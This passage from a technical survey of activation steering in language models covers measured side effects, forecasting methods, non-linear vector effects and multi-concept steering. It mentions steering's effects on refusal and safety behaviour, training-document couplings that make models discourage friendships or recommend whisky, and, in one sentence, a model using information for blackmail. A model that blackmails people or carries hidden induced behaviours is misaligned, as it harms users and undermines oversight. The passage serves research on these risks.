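Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour on average. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma-3-4B came from the vector for explaining policies clearly, which raised the initiative score by 1.09 points. In the same model, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed nine.

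Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. This control used just six combinations and one sample, but the side effects were so much larger that general disturbance is unlikely to explain them.

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. Each steered behaviour has a number a, each affected behaviour has a number b, and the effect of one on the other is roughly a × b. For example, if initiative had a = 2 and giving examples had b = 0.4, steering towards initiative would raise the score for examples by 0.8. Steering towards minimal answers, with a = −2, would lower it by the same amount. Vectors at the elaborate end of the pattern bring more initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching, while vectors at the terse end bring short, punchy answers.

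Some of this is expected, because the list includes behaviours that are near-opposites by definition, such as "initiative" and "minimal answers". Ong and colleagues checked whether such overlaps produced the result. Pairs of behaviours that almost never occur together in ordinary answers were no more common among the side effects than among all pairs. When they scored unsteered answers for the same 67 behaviours, the strongest pattern explained at most 10% of the variance, so steering seems to create most of the structure. Answer length explained at most 19% of the variance in the effects.

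The 64% figure also gives heavy weight to the largest effects, because variance is calculated from squared values. About half of the individual significant effects came mostly from something other than the main pattern. On the two Gemma models, this was true of most effects on safety behaviours, which a developer would most want to anticipate. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) also attributes unintended effects across categories of behaviour to a small number of shared directions.

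### Opposite effects in the two orders

Steering towards behaviour A can strengthen B even when steering towards B weakens A. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both orders, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases. Nearly all of these reversals also passed a stricter test of each pair.

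The a × b pattern shows how this can happen. Suppose more elaborate answers score higher on both thoroughness and disclosure, with b = 0.3 for each. If the thoroughness vector makes answers more elaborate (a = 1) and the disclosure vector makes them terser (a = −1), the first changes disclosure by +0.3 and the second changes thoroughness by −0.3. The two effects need not match, because how a vector changes the answers is separate from what raises a behaviour's score.

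Cosine similarity cannot represent such a case. The similarity between the vectors for A and B is the same in either order, so a forecast based on it must give both effects the same sign and get one wrong. To test such forecasts overall, Ong and colleagues fitted a line from similarity to effect, leaving out one behaviour at a time and predicting its effects. Plain cosine similarity explained between 1% and 19% of the variance, depending on the model. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%, but they could identify it only after measuring the effects.

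Asymmetry only partly explains this low ceiling. In the researchers' decomposition, the symmetric part of the matrix, which is the same in both orders, accounts for roughly 60% of the squared effects, so a perfect symmetric forecast could have done much better than 23%. The angle between two vectors evidently misses most of the symmetric part too. In a smaller control experiment, significant side effects occurred at every level of similarity.

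Other researchers have found the angle more useful:

- Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, report that similarity to a model's refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variance in how vectors affected safety in five of six models. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that similarity and their refusal score, but they used ordinary and borderline requests instead of deliberate attacks.
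- *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) compared emotion vectors in a speech model. The vector for "angry", built from half the speakers, had a similarity of 0.65 to the "angry" vector from the other half and 0.60 to the one for "surprise". For "sad", the nearest other emotion was 0.58 below its similarity to itself. These margins separated the emotions that steering could produce from those it could not.
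- Ogasawara, Oozeer and Abdullah (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, made vectors for traits such as sycophancy and warmth perpendicular to each other, and report that they could then steer one trait without inducing the others.

The angle between two steering vectors may predict side effects when the question concerns one well-defined direction or a few closely related ones. With 67 varied behaviours, making two vectors perpendicular does not guarantee that steering with either one will leave the other's behaviour unchanged.

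### A forecast from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues' own forecast treats the steered and the affected behaviour differently. It has two parts, both learned from between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers per model:

1. A probe for each behaviour. This is a vector r that predicts the judge's score from the activation four or five layers after the point of steering.
2. A propagation map, W. This is a table of numbers that predicts the later activation from the one at the steering layer.

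The map turns a steering vector v into an estimate of the change that will arrive at the later layer, Wv. The forecast for any other behaviour is the projection of that change onto its probe:

forecast = (Wv)·r

An invented two-dimensional example shows why the forecast can depend on which of two behaviours is steered. Let the vectors for thoroughness and disclosure be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let each behaviour's probe equal its vector. The cosine similarity is 0, which suggests no effect either way. Suppose W turns the first vector into (1, 0.5) and the second into (−0.4, 1). Steering thoroughness then has a forecast effect of 0.5 on disclosure, and steering disclosure has a forecast effect of −0.4 on thoroughness.

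The propagation map is a regression fitted to unsteered activations, whereas the J-lens uses derivatives. The map learns which early and late activations occur together in ordinary text, which may differ from what adding a vector causes.

To test the forecast, the researchers left out one steered behaviour at a time and compared the forecast ranking of its effects with the measured one. They included only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably in ordinary text. The table gives average rank correlations:

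| Forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Cosine similarity, adjusted for how activations vary | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
| Probe without the map | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Probe and map | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Copying the effects of the most similar vector already measured | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| Limit set by noise in the measurements | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

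The map beat plain cosine similarity in all three models and needed no steered text. Copying from a similar vector worked even better, but it requires having already measured many vectors. With all 67 behaviours included, the map's correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.30. Forecasts of target effects, which can use a vector's own training activations, reached higher correlations on multiple-choice questions.

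### Direction, size and missed effects

A developer may care most about whether a side effect strengthens or weakens a behaviour. In the 10% of cases with the largest forecasts, the map predicted this direction correctly 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models. Always guessing the more common direction would have been correct 50–58% of the time.

Plain cosine similarity is enough to beat that baseline. It scored 66%, 75% and 67% on its own top tenth, and the difference from the map was within the noise in every model. A symmetric measure can do this well because the two effects in a pair usually have the same sign. The map has clearer advantages in ranking the effects and in covering behaviours that have no working vector, since a probe only has to recognise a behaviour without having to produce it.

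The forecast also misses most large side effects. When it flagged 10% of cases, it caught only about a fifth of the largest 10% of effects, though it predicted the direction correctly for at least 90% of those it caught. Flagging half of all cases would catch 62–69% of these largest effects, but a developer would then have many more cases to check.

The method also does not forecast the size of an effect. Size depends more on the behaviour than on the vector, because some behaviours respond to almost any vector. Differences between behaviours explain 34–49% of the variance in size, while the choice of vector explains 5–15%. A list of the behaviours that other vectors had changed most was a better guide to the largest effects. Of the top five behaviours on that list, 42–54% were among the most affected, compared with 25–34% for the map. This list also requires earlier steering experiments.

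Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. Replacing the map's estimate with the actual change in activations, measured while steering the model, hardly improved the correlations except in Gemma-3-12B. Refitting the probes to measured side effects raised the correlations for new vectors to between 0.65 and 0.70. The later activations therefore contain much of the information needed, but a probe trained to recognise a behaviour in ordinary text doesn't extract it well. Tiwari and colleagues found a similar gap with their probe for truth and falsehood.

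### A list of behaviours and an AI judge

The three models have 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the study steered each at a single layer. The most influential vectors differed between models, so a developer would have to repeat the work for each new model. Frontier models are much larger, and no one has published a matrix like this for one.

The judge's reliability is a bigger concern. A second AI judge from another family ranked a sample of the answers almost identically (rank correlation 0.93), but two AI judges can share a mistake. For the human check, one of the researchers corrected ratings that a language model had drafted for 15 behaviours, without seeing the judge's scores. Agreement between the corrected ratings and the judge's scores reached the preset threshold of 0.70 for only four behaviours: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for beginners and using analogies. "Initiative"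 and "giving examples" fell short, and they are the affected behaviours in six of the nine strongest effects that the paper lists for Gemma-3-4B. Steering did change something about those answers, but it is less certain that the change was in initiative or giving examples.

The share of affected pairs also depends on which behaviours are listed. Many of the 67 concern how much an answer includes, which may be why elaboration dominates. None directly tests whether a model can still solve a mathematics problem.

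### Side effects on benchmarks

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) covers some of what the list leaves out. It used five steering methods to change refusal, hallucination or bias in three small models, and measured the unintended changes on other datasets. Reasoning scores moved by less than two percentage points on average. The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as sycophancy and trying to prolong a conversation, and in moral and political judgements. These scores moved by more than ten points in Llama 3.1 8B and about five in the other two models.

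The direction of a side effect did not carry over between models. Steering against answers that contradict a given text moved Gemma-2-2B towards left-leaning opinions and Llama 3.1 8B towards right-leaning ones. To limit side effects, the researchers rejected any combination of layer and strength that changed next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, the side effects of steering refusal and hallucination often more than doubled.

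In Yang and colleagues' comparison of 23 methods, side effects generally grew with the target effect. At low strengths, however, steering sometimes improved scores for unrelated abilities, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain. Damage from a weak disturbance would not depend on the vector's sign in this way. Side effects also grew when the language changed. Steering Gemma-2-2B with a difference-in-means vector raised the target concept score by 0.31 points on a two-point scale both in English and in four other languages, but the loss in relevance to the instruction rose from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages.

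If the question is only how much general damage to expect, a single number may be enough. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, take the change in the activation, δ, and compute

δᵀΣδ

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over activations h from ordinary text. The result is large when steering moves the activation along directions that the model normally uses a lot. In Qwen2.5-14B, it had a correlation beyond −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. It doesn't indicate which behaviour will change.

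*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) steered 300 features in each of four models and counted how many features in a later layer changed. Statistics computed before steering predicted part of the result in every model, but the best predictor varied. In GPT-2 it was how closely other features' directions resembled the steered one, and in Llama 3.1 8B it was how strongly the steered direction changed token scores. Llama features that the method classed as clean changed about a quarter fewer other features per unit of effect than those it classed as messy, but they were no more consistent from one text to another.

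### Couplings learned from documents

Some side effects may come from the training text. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated behaviours. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After this training, the models showed neither behaviour. When they were then fine-tuned only to explain science like a rubber duck, they also began telling users to let their friendships go. Across three characters and two models, the second behaviour appeared in 23–93% of answers to questions designed to reveal it. It never appeared in models given the same fine-tuning without the documents. Prompting or steering a model towards the first behaviour could also bring out the second.

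These links can form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style then led Qwen3.5-9B to recommend whisky in 64% of answers to the relevant questions, although no document mentioned the style and the drink together. Few developers would think to build a probe for whisky recommendations, and Ong and colleagues' method cannot forecast an effect on a behaviour that has no probe.

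## One vector that steers for four different tasks

Ong and colleagues could describe each side effect by a slope because behaviours changed almost linearly with steering strength within the usable range. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes a vector that steers a language model for four different tasks when added at four different strengths, so no slope would make sense for it. In a second experiment, adding together two vectors that each steer for one task produces a vector that steers for an unrelated third task.

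### Two assumptions about directions

The experiments test two parts of the linear representation hypothesis, which Chris Olah of Anthropic spelled out in July 2024:

- Intensity as scaling. More of a direction means more of the same concept, or more confidence that the concept is present. If a text is probably about Monday but the reference is ambiguous, the model should add a smaller amount of the Monday direction.
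- Composition as addition. A model represents two concepts together by adding their directions. For feedback in an informal style, it adds a vector for feedback and a vector for informality.

In symbols, an activation with amounts a₁ and a₂ of two concepts is

h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + the rest

We rely on the first assumption when we move a slider from 1 to 2 and expect a stronger version of the same effect, and on the second when we set two sliders at once. Olah allowed for one possible exception to scaling, features that are only ever on or off.

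### Training and results

Hewitt trained the vectors by gradient descent, with an objective that makes answers performing the task more likely. The objective also includes a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities p is from another set q:

Σ p log(p/q)

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If p gives two tokens 50% each and q gives them 90% and 10%, it is 0.51. A penalty of this kind helps keep a vector from changing the model's predictions more than the task requires.

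The experiments used common language models and common steering goals. One of the four tasks was to write answers that a language model would judge negative in sentiment, for example when asked for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop. Hewitt had used positive sentiment in related work but switched to negative because ordinary answers already tend to be slightly positive.

The first experiment used one direction v at four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding αᵢv steered for task i alone, so changing the strength changed the task. The second experiment used two vectors, v₁ for one task and v₂ for another. Their sum steered selectively for a third task. If adding the vectors had combined their effects, the sum would have steered for a mixture of the first two tasks.

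### How one direction can have several effects

Another of Hewitt's notes, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, explains why the structure of a language model doesn't rule this out. Each layer reads the residual stream before adding its output to it, so an added vector also changes the output of every later layer in a non-linear way. The non-linearity comes mainly from the feed-forward parts and the rescaling steps. Attention complicates this further by bringing in information from other positions in the text.

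Three neurons are enough to make an effect appear at one strength and vanish at a higher one. Suppose their activations at strength α are max(0, α − 1), max(0, α − 2) and max(0, α − 3), and they write to the same output direction with weights 1, −2 and 1. The total is 0 up to α = 1, rises to 1 at α = 2, falls back to 0 at α = 3 and stays there. Three more neurons with thresholds of 4, 5 and 6 could produce a different behaviour at around 5. Training a steering vector doesn't create such neurons, but it can search thousands of coordinates for a direction along which existing neurons combine like this.

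Non-linear layers are not strictly needed for either result, however, because a model chooses between outputs by comparing their scores. In this invented example, the scores add up exactly:

| Vector added | Score for task 1 | Score for task 2 | Score for task 3 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 3 | 0 | 2 | Task 1 |
| v₂ | 0 | 3 | 2 | Task 2 |
| v₁ + v₂ | 3 | 3 | 4 | Task 3 |

Both vectors contain some of task 3, but the model performs task 3 only when the two amounts are added together. Because the tasks compete, the outcome can also change as steering strength increases, as it did with "dog" and "terrier" in the theory of steering strength.

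Hewitt concludes that models process directions in a highly non-linear way, which is likely given how they are built. But the change in behaviour alone shows only that a vector's effect at one strength need not predict its effect at another, and that the effects of vectors applied separately need not predict their effect together. One could test for non-linearity by checking whether each extra unit of strength changes the log-odds between two behaviours by the same amount, as it would if all the scores were linear.

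### Strong and weak linearity

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) considers the weak claim of linearity, that some features are directions, to be well supported. Smith finds the strong claim, that all features are directions, much more speculative, because finding many linear features doesn't show that the rest are linear too.

Hewitt's experiments refute the converse of these claims, that any direction which steers for a concept represents that concept at every strength. People who build steering vectors can easily assume this. The experiments don't strictly refute either claim itself. Even the strong one is about features, so it could still be true if many directions represented no single feature. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear but objects to relying on linearity in interpretability and safety work.

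The days of the week are a more direct problem for a simple version of the strong claim. Engels and colleagues found in 2025 that language models represent them in a ring. If "one day later" were a direction, adding the same vector to any day would give the next, but moving forward a day on a ring requires a rotation. Suppose the days lie evenly around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Friday, at (−0.90, −0.43), gives (−1.28, 0.35), which is closest to Thursday rather than Saturday.

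A linear probe can still read the days from such a ring, because each day has the largest projection onto its own position. Hewitt therefore treats the ring as a milder exception, a cyclic representation of something cyclic. The ring also fits Smith's point, in the comments on the essay, that a network could consist entirely of interpretable features in a format more complicated than single directions. *belief manifolds and how to steer along them* reproduces work by Goodfire researchers whose steering method accounts for curved representations like this one.

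### Are trained vectors too unnatural to count?

Hewitt found the four-task vector by searching for a vector with four effects, not by studying how the model works. The model may never use that direction when it processes ordinary text. If so, the vector is weak evidence about a difference in means or a sparse autoencoder feature.

Hewitt anticipates this objection and sees no reason to call those other directions more natural, since an average of activations in a space of thousands of dimensions is also an odd object. Wu and colleagues also found that, on AxBench's concepts, trained vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt asks anyone who thinks the distinction is crucial to define naturalness formally and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, and thinks such a definition may well exist.

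The point about quality is less convincing than the rest of the reply. Better steering makes a vector more useful, but it doesn't show that the model uses the same direction without steering. Steering with random directions also worked for Hsu and colleagues when they trained the strengths, and few people would call those directions natural.

*Steering large language models* also gives a short derivation in favor of the difference in means. Suppose every activation is the sum of a vector z for the concept and a remainder. If the remainder has the same average μ in two sets of examples, the sets' average activations are z₁ + μ and z₂ + μ. Subtracting the first from the second leaves z₂ − z₁, so whatever else the texts contain cancels out.

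The cancellation fails if the two sets differ in some other respect, as the singular and plural sentences for GPT-2 did. More importantly for this dispute, the derivation assumes that concepts combine by addition, so it can't support that assumption. Hewitt sees some merit in the intuition, but doesn't think a difference in means necessarily produces natural interventions.

A better definition of naturalness might include the strength. Adding a difference in means at strength 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour exactly to the average activation with it. That point is often close to activations that real text produces, but the point reached at strength 4 may be far from any of them. Even the point reached at strength 1 may be far from real activations, because an average can fall where there are none. For example, the average of the activations for all seven days of the week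 falls in the empty middle of the ring they form.

The vectors that a model's neurons write are another candidate for steering. Shone and Dunlap found that these rarely add two unrelated concepts at once, which is some evidence that directions the model regularly uses are less likely than Hewitt's to have several unrelated effects. They sampled strengths that occur on ordinary text, so clamping a neuron far outside that range could have different effects.

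### Do steering vectors match learned features?

Breaking ordinary steering vectors down into sparse autoencoder features can test whether they stand for concepts. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla) does this for 950 concepts from AxBench and a set of security topics, using four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. If a vector for apple trees encodes that concept, the feature for apple trees should be among its main components. The matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, and no combination of method and layer did significantly better than chance.

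This seems to count against the idea that steering vectors encode the concepts in their labels, but the dictionary may partly explain the result. Many feature labels are unreliable, and a standard autoencoder is trained to reconstruct whole activations rather than differences between them. Its features can't have negative activity, so it can't directly represent a decrease in something, which a difference vector can contain.

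Many different vectors can also produce the same behaviour, the reverse of Hewitt's result. The LessWrong author jacob g w found several steering vectors that were perpendicular to one another but led to very similar behaviour. Braun's vectors from different kinds of training prompt pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this is unavoidable when researchers steer a single layer and judge the vector by the model's outputs. Suppose a model has 4,096 numbers per activation, and a test measures 100 numbers about the output, each of which responds linearly to a small change in the activation. The vector could then change along at least 3,996 dimensions without affecting any of the test's measurements. The test can therefore show that a vector works without showing that it is the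 model's own representation of the behaviour.

### Using several vectors at once

Hewitt cites van der Weij and colleagues (2024) and Hong and colleagues (2026), who found it difficult to steer reliably for several concepts at once and proposed improvements. Features found by interpretability can also fail in combination. For example, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen could safely suppress three features one at a time but not together.

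Some methods avoid adding separate vectors. Postmus and Abreu (2024) replace each vector with a conceptor, a matrix that describes the region where a behaviour's activations lie. The region is an ellipsoid, long in the directions the activations use most. If the activations have an average squared size of s along one of its axes, the conceptor multiplies that part of a new activation by

s / (s + c)

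where c is a chosen constant. With c = 1, an axis with s = 9 keeps 90% of its size and one with s = 0.1 keeps about 9%. Conceptors can be combined by versions of the logical operations AND, OR and NOT. The AND of two conceptors mainly preserves directions that both behaviours use. Postmus and Abreu report that combining goals in this way worked better than adding steering vectors on a set of tasks.

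*Steering language models in multiple directions* describes K-steering, a method that targets several behaviours together from the start, using a classifier that recognises all of them. In a trial on conversational tone, a classifier assigned the steered models' answers to several tones at once, and the researchers read the answers the same way. They expect the method to work for most tasks where someone can train an accurate classifier. Tone may be an easy case, since a reply can be both friendly and concise, while many other pairs of goals conflict.

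### What to test before offering a slider

If a developer tested the four-task vector only at α₁ and labelled it with the first task, the label would be wrong at the other three strengths. The developer would still have good grounds for the label, because the vector would produce the predicted behaviour at α₁ and a random direction of equal length presumably wouldn't. Testing only the lowest and highest strengths wouldn't be enough either, since a different behaviour could appear in between.

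No one has shown that directions found by interpretability often change this drastically. High strengths more commonly damage the text. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) used steering vectors to control the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries. The vectors worked, but high strengths consistently made the summaries degenerate. Less often, high strengths change the behaviour itself, as when strong steering with Anthropic's "anger" vector made the model disclose information openly instead of using it for blackmail.

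A vector can have an abrupt effect even when its meaning stays the same. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models steering as a change in how likely a model considers a concept before it takes the prompt into account. Examples in the prompt supply evidence, and their effect adds to that of steering in log-odds. Suppose a behaviour starts at log-odds of −6 and each unit of steering strength adds 2. Its probability is 12% at strength 2, 50% at strength 3 and 88% at strength 4. If examples in the prompt add another 4, the same rise happens between strengths 0 and 2. A strength that is safe with few examples could therefore be too high with many.

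Hewitt recommends expecting a network to process any intervention in a complex way, and relying on strong evaluations. For a control parameter, that means testing what it does at each strength people will use, on prompts like theirs, and in combination with any other parameters they can change. Five sliders, each with four settings besides off, have 20 settings to test individually, 160 pairs of settings, and 3,125 combinations in total. A developer who can't test them all can let people use only one slider at a time, or offer a few combinations that have passed.
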